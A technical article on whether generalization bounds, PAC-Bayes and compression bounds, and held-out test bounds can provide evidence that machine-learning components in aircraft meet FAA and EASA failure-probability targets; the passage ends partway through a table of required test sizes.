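# Generalization bounds and conformal prediction as evidence for quantitative safety targets

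## Failure-probability targets and the statistics needed to test them

Aviation authorities set numerical limits on how often an airliner's systems may fail, with stricter limits for more harmful failures. A failure that slightly increases the pilots' workload may happen occasionally, while one that would destroy the aircraft may occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers developed these limits for physical parts such as pumps, valves and circuits, which break at measurable rates. Manufacturers now also want to install machine-learning components, such as a neural network that finds the runway in a camera image. Such a network gives some wrong answers even when nothing in the aircraft has broken, so anyone seeking to certify it must show that wrong answers are rare enough.

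Makers of learned components have proposed three statistical tools for testing whether those components meet failure-probability targets. A generalization bound is an upper limit, holding with stated confidence, on a model's error on new data from the same distribution as its training data. Developers can compute it from the training data alone, and the European regulator has asked applicants for such bounds. A held-out test bound comes from the model's errors on data not used in training or model selection. Conformal prediction turns a model's outputs into prediction sets, such as a range of distances to the runway, that contain the true value with a chosen probability. The probabilities from these tools usually refer to a single prediction, while the aviation targets are very small probabilities of failure per hour of flight.

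### Severity classes and their limits

The limits belong to paragraph 25.1309 of the American and European rules for large aeroplanes. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains how to comply with it in an advisory circular, *System Design and Analysis* (2024). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) publishes its counterpart alongside neighbouring paragraphs in *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*. Both agencies use "failure conditions" to mean states of the aircraft that result from one or more failures or errors and affect the aircraft or the people in it. They sort these conditions by severity and give each class a target failure rate, which is the highest average failure probability allowed in a safety assessment.

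| Class | Typical effect | Term in the rule | Average probability per flight hour, on the order of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, slightly more work for the crew | Probable | $10^{-3}$ or less (the documents differ) |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | Remote | $10^{-5}$ or less |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people | Extremely remote | $10^{-7}$ or less |
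| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, usually with loss of the aeroplane | Extremely improbable | $10^{-9}$ or less |

The FAA defines the average as the number of times the condition is predicted to occur during the operating life of all aeroplanes of the type, divided by the total hours they will fly. In practice, analysts compute the probability that the condition occurs on a typical flight of mean duration, then divide by that duration.

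On the minor class the documents do not quite agree. The FAA gives a range with two ends, from the order of $10^{-3}$ down to $10^{-5}$. In its text EASA defines "probable" only as more frequent than about $10^{-5}$, with no ceiling, yet its summary table for the same guidance puts minor conditions below $10^{-3}$. An older scale, which Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, reproduce from an industry standard, is looser still on the American side: there the FAA's "probable" stretches from $10^{-5}$ all the way up to 1. Little hangs on this for conventional equipment, because both agencies add that an applicant need not show the number for minor conditions at all. Common industry practice suffices. So the target that statistics could most easily reach is also the one for which regulators have not demanded a numerical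 showing. (The European wording dates from 2021. In EASA's *Regular update of CS-25* (2026) the agency proposes changes on safety assessment standards, one of twenty items it regards as uncontroversial.)

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from a fairly rough calculation. According to the FAA, British regulators certifying Concorde in the 1960s estimated about one severe accident per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of these accidents to aircraft systems. That gave $10^{-7}$ per hour for all system failures together. To avoid adding up every hazard on the aircraft, they assumed that no more than a hundred failure conditions could be catastrophic and gave each an equal share, $10^{-9}$. EASA gives the same account and acknowledges that the hundred was chosen "arbitrarily". *Understanding 'one in a billion' in aircraft system safety assessments* (Vincent, 2021) starts from a higher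 accident rate, four per million hours in the 1970s, and reaches the same target by treating it as an improvement on that rate.

Before certification, engineers calculate a rate of $10^{-9}$ from larger numbers rather than observing it directly. In one of the FAA's examples, a hidden fault is present with probability 1/1000 and a further failure occurs at $10^{-6}$ per hour; if the two are independent, the product is $10^{-9}$ per hour. The rule requires something like this, since it allows no single failure, however improbable, to have a catastrophic result. The FAA also warns that a calculated $10^{-9}$ is not conclusive if experience indicates that the condition can occur, and that the numbers apply only to hazards that are "statistically controllable". A fair part of the dispute is over whether a neural network's errors are statistically controllable.

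### Why software has an assurance level instead

Conventional software falls outside failure-probability targets. Pumps have a failure rate because they wear out, but programs don't wear out. When a program does the wrong thing, the cause is a mistake in the requirements, design or code that was there from the start. The FAA notes that engineers could traditionally find such mistakes in simple systems by exhaustive testing and inspection. They can't do this for complex systems, either because nobody can list all the system's states or because it would take too many tests.

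The agencies therefore ask for development assurance, which is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors, with a rigour that depends on the severity of the failure condition. In the scale that Durand and colleagues reproduce, level A is for software that could contribute to a catastrophic condition, B for hazardous, C for major and D for minor. The industry standard DO-178C (ED-12C in Europe) lists objectives for each level. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* states that an applicant who uses the standard should meet all the objectives for the assigned level. Much of the work consists of linking every requirement to the lines of code that implement it, the tests of those lines and the test results, and making sure that no code lacks a requirement.

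Level A is thus evidence about how people wrote and checked a program, not a claim that it fails less than once in a billion hours. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) points out that the standards deliberately avoid failure probabilities for software. Analysts also leave software errors out of the fault trees they use to calculate how component failures combine. The only link between the level and the probability target is that the severity class determines both.

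This tracing does not work for a learned model. Durand and colleagues, two of whom worked at the autonomous-flight company Xwing, observe that such a model may have millions of parameters, that different inputs use different subsets of them, and that training sets their values from examples, so no parameter corresponds to a requirement. Engineers cannot read the inner layers' representations of the data. A developer who finds a wrong answer cannot fix it by correcting a faulty line of code, and retraining may fix that answer but introduce other errors. More importantly, everyone expects some errors to remain after the best possible development work, and an assurance level does not include a measure of how many.

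Durand and colleagues assign the learned function both an assurance level and a failure probability. In their illustrative hazard analysis, they classify failure to detect the runway as a major condition, with assurance level C and a failure-probability limit of $10^{-4}$ per approach. Pai includes "insufficient performance" of the learned component in the fault tree alongside hardware failures, calls this a departure from convention, and expects regulators to require both assignments. The component would still need evidence of careful development, but it would also need evidence that it meets the probability limit.

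### How a deterministic model can fail with a probability

One might object that a failure probability makes no sense for a trained model that no longer learns in service. Such a model is deterministic. It always returns the same output for the same input, so on any particular image it is either always right or always wrong.

The chance lies in which images turn up. Let $f$ be the model, $X$ the set of possible inputs and $\Pr_X(x)$ the probability that input $x$ occurs in operation. Let $\mathbf{1}_f(x)$ equal 1 if the model's answer to $x$ is wrong and 0 if it is right. Pai then defines the failure probability as

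$$p = \Pr(f(x) \neq y) = \sum_{x \in X} \mathbf{1}_f(x)\,\Pr{}_X(x),$$

where $y$ is the correct answer. The sum adds up the probabilities of all the inputs on which the model errs; for continuous inputs an integral takes its place. Over a long run of operation, $p$ is the share of inputs that the model gets wrong. Pai counts every wrong answer as a failure. A safety assessment may want to count only the errors that matter to safety, and then $\mathbf{1}_f(x)$ equals 1 for those alone.

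Suppose a network that detects "no entry" signs while an aircraft taxis misses every sign with snow on it and no others. If one image in 10,000 shows a snowy sign, the network's failure probability $p$ is $10^{-4}$. At an airport where one image in 20 shows a snowy sign, $p$ is 0.05, which is 500 times as high, even though the network's parameters are the same. A failure probability is a property of a model together with a distribution of inputs, so a claim about it is incomplete unless it specifies both.

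This definition also connects safety engineering with learning theory. A model's generalization error is its expected loss on new data. Pai proves that for a yes-or-no classifier, with a loss of 1 for each wrong answer and 0 for each right one, the generalization error equals the failure probability $p$. Any bound on the generalization error is therefore also a bound on $p$.

The averaging in the formula, however, fits poorly with aviation practice. It lets a model do badly in fog if fog is rare. The FAA tells applicants that they should usually assign probability 1 to a condition the aircraft is designed for, such as landing in very low visibility. It accepts smaller probabilities for some conditions, such as $10^{-2}$ per flight for a head wind above 25 knots at takeoff or landing. If authorities apply the probability-1 convention to learned components, the relevant $p$ for a landing camera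 approved for fog would be its value in fog, and the test images would have to be taken in fog.

### What a statistical guarantee asserts

Since nobody can list all inputs, nobody can compute the sum. One has to estimate $p$ from a sample, and the inference needs an assumption about how the sample arose. The usual one is that the data are i.i.d., that is, independent draws from one fixed distribution. The probability of the whole sample is then the product of the probabilities of its members:

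$$\Pr(z_1, \dots, z_n) = \Pr(z_1)\Pr(z_2)\cdots\Pr(z_n).$$

Here each $z_i$ is an input together with its correct answer. For a guarantee about flight, the inputs the model receives in service must also come from the same distribution.

Exchangeability is a weaker condition, which requires only that reordering the data leaves their joint distribution unchanged. All i.i.d. data are exchangeable, but exchangeable data need not be i.i.d. If someone picks one airport at random and photographs its signs in random order, the pictures are exchangeable because every order is equally likely. They are not independent, because the first picture gives information about the airport and therefore about the other pictures. Successive frames from a moving camera are neither independent nor exchangeable, because each frame is nearly a copy of the one before and shuffling the frames would break that pattern.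 An hour of video at ten frames a second therefore contains 36,000 images but far fewer independent pieces of evidence.

Given i.i.d. data, a typical guarantee has two parts, an error limit $\varepsilon$ and a confidence parameter $\delta$:

$$\Pr(p \le \varepsilon) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

In words, the failure probability $p$ is at most $\varepsilon$, with confidence $1-\delta$. Here $\varepsilon$ limits the chance that the model gets the next input wrong, and $\delta$ limits the chance that the bound is false because the data used to compute it happened to be too favorable. If a thousand teams each drew their own data and computed a bound with $\delta = 0.001$, on average up to one of them would get a false bound, and that team would have no way of knowing. In the inequality that Pai uses, $\varepsilon$ instead limits the difference between the true error and the measured error, so the limit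 on $p$ is the measured error plus $\varepsilon$.

The FAA attaches no confidence level to its targets, so they don't determine $\delta$. It asks applicants to treat uncertainty conservatively, and it interprets "on the order of" as allowing a factor of two for major conditions and three for the rarer ones. But when the bound is false, $p$ could be anything up to 1, so the failure probability averaged over possible datasets can be as high as roughly $\varepsilon + \delta$. By that strict measure, an $\varepsilon$ of $10^{-9}$ with a $\delta$ of $10^{-3}$ would guarantee only about $10^{-3}$. Pai, whose example has a target of $10^{-3}$ per hour, sets $\delta$ to the same order of magnitude. The same could be done fairly easily for the severe classes, because $\delta$ enters such formulas through a logarithm. In Pai's formula, reducing $\delta$ from $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-9}$ less than triples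 the data required, whereas tightening $\varepsilon$ increases it far more.

### From predictions to flight hours

A target stated per hour must also be converted to a limit on the error probability per prediction. If a model makes $r$ predictions an hour and errs on each with probability $p$, the probability of at least one error in the hour is at most $r \times p$, whether or not the errors are independent. The model therefore meets a target of $T$ per hour if $p \le T/r$.

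Take a camera model that runs ten times a second, which makes 36,000 predictions an hour, and suppose that any single error were catastrophic. The target of $10^{-9}$ per hour would leave

$$\frac{10^{-9}}{36{,}000} \approx 2.8 \times 10^{-14}$$

per prediction. That is one error in 36 trillion images, or in some 114,000 years of continuous filming by one camera. The same division gives about $2.8 \times 10^{-12}$ for a hazardous condition, $2.8 \times 10^{-10}$ for a major one and $2.8 \times 10^{-8}$ for a minor one.

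The result depends on how the aircraft uses the model. For a condition that can arise only in one phase of flight, the FAA wants the target met per flight and does not let applicants average the risk over the hours of cruise. A landing camera that runs for three minutes per flight makes 1,800 predictions, so the allowed error probability for each is about $5.6 \times 10^{-13}$. Errors also tend to come in runs. If the model typically misreads fifty frames in a row, there are fifty times fewer episodes of error than wrong frames, and a per-frame error probability of $1.4 \times 10^{-12}$ would meet the original hourly target. The dependence between frames that undermines the statistics therefore also loosens the per-frame requirement.

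The assumption that an error on one frame would crash the aircraft is extreme, and a design for which it held would probably violate the rule against catastrophic single failures. Designers put filters, monitors and second sensors between the model and the controls. These can raise the model's allowable failure probability by many orders of magnitude, if someone can show that they work when the model fails. Without that allowance, the four classes require per-prediction failure probabilities between roughly $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-14}$. Which of these targets can statistical evidence support, and under what assumptions?

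## Bounds computed from the training data

A model's error rate on its training data nearly always underestimates its failure probability, because training searches for parameters that make that error rate small. The model fits some patterns that also hold for new inputs and others that are accidents of the sample. In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) gave random labels to the training images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, so that there were only accidents to learn. A network with 600 hidden units trained on them got 0.7% of the training labels wrong and 50.8% of the test labels wrong, which is no better than tossing a coin. With true labels, the same kind of network got 0.1% of the training labels and 1.8% of the test labels wrong. Nobody could tell from the training errors alone that only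 the network trained on true labels had learned anything about digits.

A generalization bound adds an allowance to the training error. The allowance is smaller when there are more training examples and larger when the training procedure had more freedom in choosing the model. The bounds below differ mainly in how they measure that freedom. All assume that the training data are i.i.d. and come from the same distribution as the inputs the model receives in service.

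### From one fixed model to an infinite family

Suppose first that someone fixes a model before collecting any data, so that training plays no part. Let $p$ be its failure probability, $n$ the number of examples and $\hat p$ the share of them that it gets wrong. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the chance that $\hat p$ falls short of $p$ by more than $s$ is at most $e^{-2ns^2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $s$ gives a bound with confidence $1-\delta$:

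$$p \le \hat p + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Logarithms here are natural. A trained model breaks the assumption, because the data helped to choose it. If there were $M$ candidates, each had a chance of up to $e^{-2ns^2}$ of looking better than it is by more than $s$. The chance that at least one of them does so is at most the sum of these chances, $Me^{-2ns^2}$. This step is the union bound, and it leads to the form that Walker and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results*, take as their starting point:

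$$p \le \hat p + \sqrt{\frac{\log(M/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

This bound holds for all $M$ candidates at once, so it holds for whichever one training selects. Because $M$ appears only inside a logarithm, choosing among a thousand models instead of one adds 6.9 to the numerator. But a neural network with a million 32-bit parameters has $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings. The logarithm of that number is about 22 million, so bringing the allowance down to 0.1 would take about 1.1 billion examples.

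Counting settings is wasteful, because many of them give the same answers on any finite set of inputs. In 1971 Vapnik and Chervonenkis replaced the count with what is now the VC dimension, $d$: the largest number of inputs that a family of models can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can split three points in all eight ways, provided the points do not lie on one line, but they can't do this for any four points, so their VC dimension is 3. EASA's *Concept Paper*, its guidance for applicants who use machine learning, prints a bound of this type. It limits the generalization gap $G$, the absolute difference between the true error and the training error:

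$$G < \sqrt{\frac{d\,\log(2n/d) + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

For example, with a VC dimension of $10^6$ and $10^9$ training examples, the formula gives a gap of 0.087, so a model with no training errors might still fail on nearly 9% of new inputs. A gap of 0.001 would need about $1.7\times10^{13}$ examples, or some 55,000 years of filming at ten images a second. That gap would still be more than 30,000 times the loosest per-prediction limit for the ten-images-a-second camera, which is $2.8\times10^{-8}$ and follows from the target for minor conditions.

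Assuming a VC dimension of a million also favors the applicant. Dziugaite and Roy report upper limits on the VC dimension between 26 million and 187 million for networks with 0.3 to 2.4 million parameters. The true values may be lower, but the VC dimension is typically at least the number of parameters, so such a bound stays vacuous until there are more examples than parameters. On MNIST, a first layer of 72 units already has too many parameters, with 56,448 weights for 55,000 training images. EASA also considers the values for large networks often too large to be useful.

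### Description length and distance from a prior

The union bound divides $\delta$ equally among all the candidates. It remains valid if the shares are unequal, so long as someone settles them before seeing the data and they add up to no more than $\delta$. A compression bound gives larger shares to models with shorter descriptions. Let $C(h)$ be the number of bits needed to write down model $h$ in a code fixed in advance. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, use such a bound for language models. Without the terms they add for random text generation, it reads

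$$p \le \hat p + \sqrt{\frac{C(h)\log 2 + 2\log C(h) + \log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The first term in the numerator accounts for the bits in the description, and the second for stating how many there are. The description may refer to anything that existed before the data did, such as a public pretrained network, so only the changes made to that network count toward its length. A model with eight billion parameters can therefore have a description of 80 bits. But the guarantee is void if the pretrained network was trained on the examples used to compute the bound, and this is hard to rule out with public benchmarks.

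A PAC-Bayes bound extends the idea to a randomized model, which draws its parameters afresh from a distribution $Q$ for every prediction. Before seeing the data, the developer fixes another distribution $P$ over parameter settings, the prior. Training then produces $Q$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far $Q$ has moved from $P$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = \mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}\left[\log\frac{Q(h)}{P(h)}\right].$$

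Its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The divergence is zero if $Q$ equals $P$ and large if $Q$ concentrates on settings that were improbable under $P$. When $Q$ consists of a single model, the divergence is $\log(1/P(h))$, and a prior that favors short descriptions leads back to compression bounds. Let $\hat p_Q$ and $p_Q$ be the randomized model's average errors on the training data and on new data. The version that Dziugaite and Roy use is

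$$\mathrm{kl}(\hat p_Q\|p_Q) \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \log(n/\delta)}{n-1},$$

where $\mathrm{kl}$ compares two error rates $a$ and $b$ by the formula $a\log(a/b) + (1-a)\log\big((1-a)/(1-b)\big)$. The bound on the true error is the largest $p_Q$ that satisfies the inequality, which a computer finds numerically.

With no training errors, the left side becomes $-\log(1-p_Q)$, which is almost exactly $p_Q$ for small values. The bound then shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, much faster than the square-root formulas above. For example, if the divergence is 5,000 nats and $\delta$ is 0.001, the bound needs at least about $5\times10^{10}$ examples to establish a failure probability of $10^{-7}$. That is 160 years of filming at ten images a second, if successive images were independent. The square-root form would require $2.5\times10^{17}$ examples. Even if training had not changed the distribution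 at all, the logarithmic term alone would still require about 260 million.

### Bounds that say something about neural networks

The figure of 5,000 nats is realistic. Dziugaite and Roy measured divergences from 5,144 to 8,558 in the work that produced the first non-vacuous bounds for deep networks with many more parameters than training examples. They trained several networks in the ordinary way to classify whether an MNIST digit was above four. They then put a normal distribution around each weight and adjusted the centers and widths over 200,000 steps to minimize the PAC-Bayes bound itself. Wide distributions reduce the divergence but raise the training error, so minimizing the bound favors a large region of parameter settings that all work fairly well. They centered the prior on the network's random starting weights, which do not depend on the data. The resulting bounds were 16.1% to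 22.3%, for randomized networks whose test error was 3.2% to 3.5%. For the network trained on random labels, the divergence was 201,131 and the bound exceeded 100%, so this calculation did distinguish learning from memorizing.

*Tighter risk certificates for neural networks* (Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues, 2021) brought the bound much closer to the test error. On all ten digits, it reached a bound of about 2.3% for a randomized network with a test error of about 1.4%, according to the comparison in *Escaping Parameter Space* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

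Recent work has concentrated on ordinary networks with fixed parameters and on harder images. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) bounds the error of such a network through a simpler substitute. Göring and colleagues train five extra networks, each on four fifths of the data, and measure how well the left-out images cluster by class in the last hidden layer. They then check how often the extra networks agree with the final one on unlabelled images. Both methods need data kept separate from training for the final calculation, so they fall between a training-data bound and a test.

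| Work | Images | Model covered | Data kept apart | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy | MNIST, two classes | Randomized | None | 3.2–3.5% | 16.1–22.3% |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | MNIST | Randomized | None | about 1.4% | about 2.3% |
| Bazinet and colleagues, compressed substitute | MNIST | Fixed | Unlabelled | 0.5% | 3.5% |
| Bazinet and colleagues, randomized substitute | CIFAR-10 | Fixed | Unlabelled | 5.8% | 28.1% |
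| Göring and colleagues | MNIST | Fixed | Left-out fifths, unlabelled | 0.6% | 2.6% |
| Göring and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Fixed | Left-out fifths, unlabelled | 4.3% | 12.4% |
| Göring and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | Fixed | Left-out fifths, unlabelled | 19.4% | 44.6% |

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small color photographs in 10 and 100 classes, respectively. Bazinet and colleagues also report lower figures, 1.79% on MNIST and 17.36% on CIFAR-10, but note that these effectively come from a held-out test. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) uses a method that relies more strictly on training data. It certifies error bounds of 8.8% to 9.4% for deep convolutional networks on MNIST, compared with test errors of 0.8% to 1.0%. In the same experiments, classical bounds based on the weights exceeded 100% at around 100,000 parameters.

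For language models, Lotfi and colleagues obtained the first non-vacuous bounds in 2024, using compression. During pretraining, they let the weights change only within a small random subspace of low-rank updates, so that a short code could describe the result. They then bounded the model's loss in predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). "Non-vacuous" means only that the bound is better than the loss from uniform guessing. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) reports a measured loss of 7.37 bits per token for the small model GPT-2 and a bound of 14.84, compared with 15.62 for uniform guessing. A loss of 7.37 bits is equivalent to choosing among about 165 equally likely tokens, and 14.84 bits to choosing among about 29,000, out of a vocabulary of some 50,000.

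Bounds on narrower tasks are more informative. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, fine-tuned "judges", which decide whether another model's answer is safe. On BeaverTails, a collection of 300,567 labelled exchanges, judges trained with ordinary low-rank fine-tuning took 0.8 to 28 million bits to describe, and the bound on their error rate was 100%. The most compact method needed as few as 80 bits in one configuration and gave bounds between 16.9% and 22.6%. With so many examples, a description of a few hundred bits adds only one to three percentage points to the bound, so most of the bound is the judge's own error rate. Zhu and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, then trained a much more compressible version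 to imitate it. They could guarantee an accuracy within 6% to 11% of the compressible version's measured accuracy.

These results show that theory can give numerical bounds for large networks, contrary to the old view. The bounds are still far too high for aviation. The lowest bound in the table is about 800,000 times the camera's loosest per-prediction limit. Better mathematics alone could not lower it enough, because a valid bound cannot be below the true error, and every network in the table errs on at least one image in 200. A runway detector would first have to be far more accurate than these networks, and its developers would then need the billions of examples from the second illustration to prove that it was.

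### Arguments that the looseness is unavoidable

Some theorists doubt that these bounds can get much tighter. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) criticize uniform convergence, the strategy behind the union and VC bounds. Uniform convergence means that, for nearly every dataset one might draw, every model in a family has an error on that dataset close to its true error. Nagarajan and Kolter show that even shrinking the family to the models that the training procedure actually produces may not help.

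In one experiment, a network learns to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, and it does well on new points. The researchers then move each training point straight across to the other sphere and change its label to match. The new dataset is correctly labelled and was as likely to be drawn as the original, but the network gets almost all of it wrong because it has memorized small regions around its training points. New points almost never land in those regions, so the network's true error is still near zero. But a uniform bound must also hold for this network on the altered dataset, where the measured error is near one. The bound must therefore allow for a gap close to 1 between measured and true error, even though the network generalizes well.

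The argument is a reason for caution about fixed networks and one style of proof. Adding noise to the weights can blur such memorized regions, which may be one reason bounds for randomized networks have worked better.

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proves that when a family of models is rich enough to fit arbitrary labels, no bound computed only from the training set and the trained model can be tight for all distributions. The same training set and model could arise whether or not unseen inputs follow the learned rule, and the bound has the same value in both cases. It must be high to be valid when they do not, so it is loose when they do. Taking the training algorithm into account helps only partly, since an algorithm that learns certain distributions well cannot have a bound that is tight everywhere. The theorem therefore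 rules out a formula that regulators could apply to every network and expect to be informative. An applicant for certification, however, needs a tight bound for only one runway detector and one distribution of images, which the theorem allows if the prior happens to suit the task.

A more practical objection is that a PAC-Bayes bound applies to a network that draws new weights for each prediction, and nobody proposes to install such a network in an aircraft. A low average failure probability over $Q$ doesn't guarantee a low failure rate for any particular setting of the weights. If the average is $10^{-7}$, one setting in a thousand could still fail at a rate of $10^{-4}$. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (Than and Phan, 2025) points out that compression bounds have a similar limitation. The bound that Lotfi and colleagues obtained for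 the language model LLaMA2 holds for a version with weights rounded to two bits, and may be false for the original.

Randomizing the weights also makes the bound looser. Göring and colleagues added a small amount of noise to the weights of a network trained on CIFAR-10, and its accuracy fell to 67%. A simple classifier that used the noisy network's last hidden layer still got 84% right. They suggest that the final layer is the fragile part, and that this makes bounds that depend on noisy weights looser.

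### How defenders of the bounds reply

The most effective reply so far has been to choose a better prior. The prior can be based on data, as long as it does not depend on the examples used to compute the bound. A developer can therefore train on one part of the data, center the prior on the result, and compute the bound on the rest. Bazinet and colleagues used 20% of their MNIST training data and 60% or 70% of their CIFAR-10 data to set the prior. The divergence fell to 4.7 nats on MNIST and 1.6 on CIFAR-10, a thousandth of the values from 2017. The randomized networks had error bounds of 2.3% on MNIST and 14.0% on CIFAR-10, against test errors of 0.8% and 11.3%. In the second illustration, a divergence of 4.7 nats would reduce the number of examples required from $5\times10^{10}$ to about $3\times10^8$.

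A divergence of one or two nats, however, means that the network barely changed after the first stage, so the remaining data contributed little to training and served mostly as a test set. Bazinet and colleagues noticed the same thing in their compression experiments on CIFAR-10, where the model with the best bound improved only marginally, if at all, after pretraining. Data-dependent priors therefore tighten the bounds largely by turning them into held-out test bounds.

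Others have tried to remove the randomness. One way, for yes-or-no questions, is to take a majority vote over $Q$, which always gives the same answer to the same input. Whenever the vote is wrong, at least half of $Q$ is wrong, so the vote's error is at most twice that of the randomized model. Vidot's doctoral thesis, written with Airbus, *Vers la certification des systèmes avioniques basés sur l'apprentissage automatique* (2022), proposes PAC-Bayes bounds for such votes as certification evidence and extends them to slightly perturbed inputs. Biggs and Guedj derived PAC-Bayes bounds that apply directly to fixed networks, but only for a special class with one hidden layer.

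The substitute method of Bazinet and colleagues works for any network. If $f$ is the installed network and $h$ a simpler one with a good bound of its own, $f$ can be wrong only where $h$ is wrong or the two disagree:

$$p(f) \le p(h) + \Pr(f(X) \neq h(X)).$$

Developers can measure how often the compressed substitute and the original network disagree using unlabelled images, which are easy to obtain. On MNIST, the substitute had an error bound of 2.5%, and accounting for disagreement raised the bound to 3.5% for the original network. On CIFAR-10, the bound rose from 20% to 35%, although the original network errs on only 5.8% of images. A safety case at $10^{-7}$ would need a substitute that meets that target and almost never disagrees with the original, in which case the developer might as well deploy the substitute instead.

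Walker and Lomuscio propose to use formal verification, in which software proves that a network gives the right answer everywhere within some region of inputs. A test examines single points, whereas a proof covers every point of a region, so it seems that the proof should tighten the bound. Their method fixes the network before drawing the evaluation data. If the verified region contains a share $q$ of the input distribution, the allowance in their closed formula comes, for large $n$, to roughly

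$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n(1+q)}}.$$

The improvement over the fixed-model bound is small. Verifying 90% of the distribution reduces the allowance by about a quarter, and even $q=1$ reduces it only by a factor of $\sqrt 2$, although a network proved correct everywhere has no errors at all. Walker and Lomuscio acknowledge this and attribute it to the inequalities they used to get an explicit formula. A more direct bound is $p \le 1-q$, since all errors must lie outside the verified region. Both bounds require knowing $q$, which Walker and Lomuscio assume is given. Supporting a target of $10^{-7}$ with the direct bound would require showing that at most one in ten million operational inputs falls outside the region, which is again a claim about a very small probability. So far, verification tools can mainly certify small neighborhoods around individual inputs.

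### Reasons to compute them anyway

A held-out test set usually gives a tighter bound than the training data does. With 10,000 test images, Dziugaite and Roy could set an upper bound on their original networks' error only half a percentage point above the measured value. But one advantage of training-data bounds is that they let a developer train on every labelled example, which matters when examples are scarce. Lamb and colleagues obtained non-vacuous bounds from as few as 792 examples.

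The bounds also hold for all candidate models at once, so a developer can compare many and pick the best after seeing the results. In a compression bound, recording which of $K$ configurations was chosen adds about $\log_2 K$ bits to the description, or about ten bits for a thousand configurations. A test set is no longer valid if developers repeatedly choose models by their scores on it, unless they correct for the number of attempts.

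Developers can also use the terms of a bound to find what limits a model. In 39 of the 40 combinations of model, dataset and loss that Lamb and colleagues examined, ranking the fine-tuning methods by description length gave the same order as ranking them by tightness of the bound, and the size of the underlying model mattered less. They could also use the bound to see how far to round the weights. Two bits per weight worked best with about a thousand examples, and four bits worked best with tens of thousands or more. Göring and colleagues split their bound into terms and tested whether one of them, the clustering of images by class, causally affects generalization. When they added a training penalty that pushed images of the same class apart in the hidden layers, training accuracy stayed near 100%, but accuracy on new images of house numbers fell toward the 10% expected from guessing.

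Developers who choose a model purely by its bound can end up with a less accurate one. On BeaverTails, the compact judges with the best bounds had test error rates 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than the ordinary fine-tuned judges, whose bounds were vacuous. In an aircraft, the model with the lower error rate would be the safer choice, but the evidence for that lower rate would have to come from a test.

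## Bounds from held-out tests

To compute a held-out test bound, a developer freezes the model, counts its errors on inputs not used for training or model selection, and calculates an upper limit on $p$ from the count. The inputs must be drawn independently from the operational distribution.

Under these conditions, the bound does not depend on the model's complexity. Training-data bounds include complexity terms to account for a search through many candidates, any of which might look good on the data by luck. Testing a frozen model involves no search. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) bases its proof on the fact that once the classifier is fixed, its errors on fresh i.i.d. inputs are i.i.d. too. Whatever the model's size, each test input is like a toss of the same biased coin, which comes up "error" with probability $p$.

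To establish a failure probability of $10^{-7}$ at $\delta = 0.001$, a held-out test with no failures needs 69 million examples, while a PAC-Bayes bound with a divergence of 5,000 nats needs about 50 billion. However, the developer cannot train on the test examples, and the test's bound covers only the frozen model, so the test has to start again after any retraining.

### Counting failures

Suppose the model makes no errors on $n$ test inputs. If its failure probability is $p$, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^n$. The bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance has fallen to $\delta$, because any worse model would have been even less likely to pass. Setting $(1-p)^n = \delta$ gives $p = 1 - \delta^{1/n}$, which for small $p$ is almost exactly $\log(1/\delta)/n$. The number of failure-free tests required is therefore

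$$n = \frac{\log(1/\delta)}{p}.$$

At 95% confidence $\log(1/\delta)$ is 3.0, so the bound is three divided by the number of tests.

If the model makes $k$ errors, the same reasoning applies to the chance of seeing $k$ or fewer. The bound is then the $p$ that solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}p^j(1-p)^{n-j} = \delta.$$

Statisticians call this the Clopper–Pearson upper bound, after Clopper and Pearson's 1934 paper. In machine learning it is also called binomial tail inversion, and *Improving Generalization Bounds for VC Classes Using the Hypergeometric Tail Inversion* (2021) credits Langford's 2005 tutorial with using it as a unifying framework for test bounds. The bound is easy to compute. For rare failures at 95% confidence, it is about $4.7/n$ after one error, $6.3/n$ after two and $17/n$ after ten.

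Hoeffding's inequality, which gave the earlier bound for a model fixed in advance, also applies to held-out tests. If the model makes no errors, showing with confidence $1-\delta$ that its failure probability is at most $p$ requires $n = \log(1/\delta)/(2p^2)$ test examples, so the number required grows in proportion to $1/p^2$.

| Failure probability to establish, at 95% confidence | Independent tests, no failures | Independent tests, one failure | Hoeffding, no failures |
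|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | 3,000 | 4,700 | 1.5 million |
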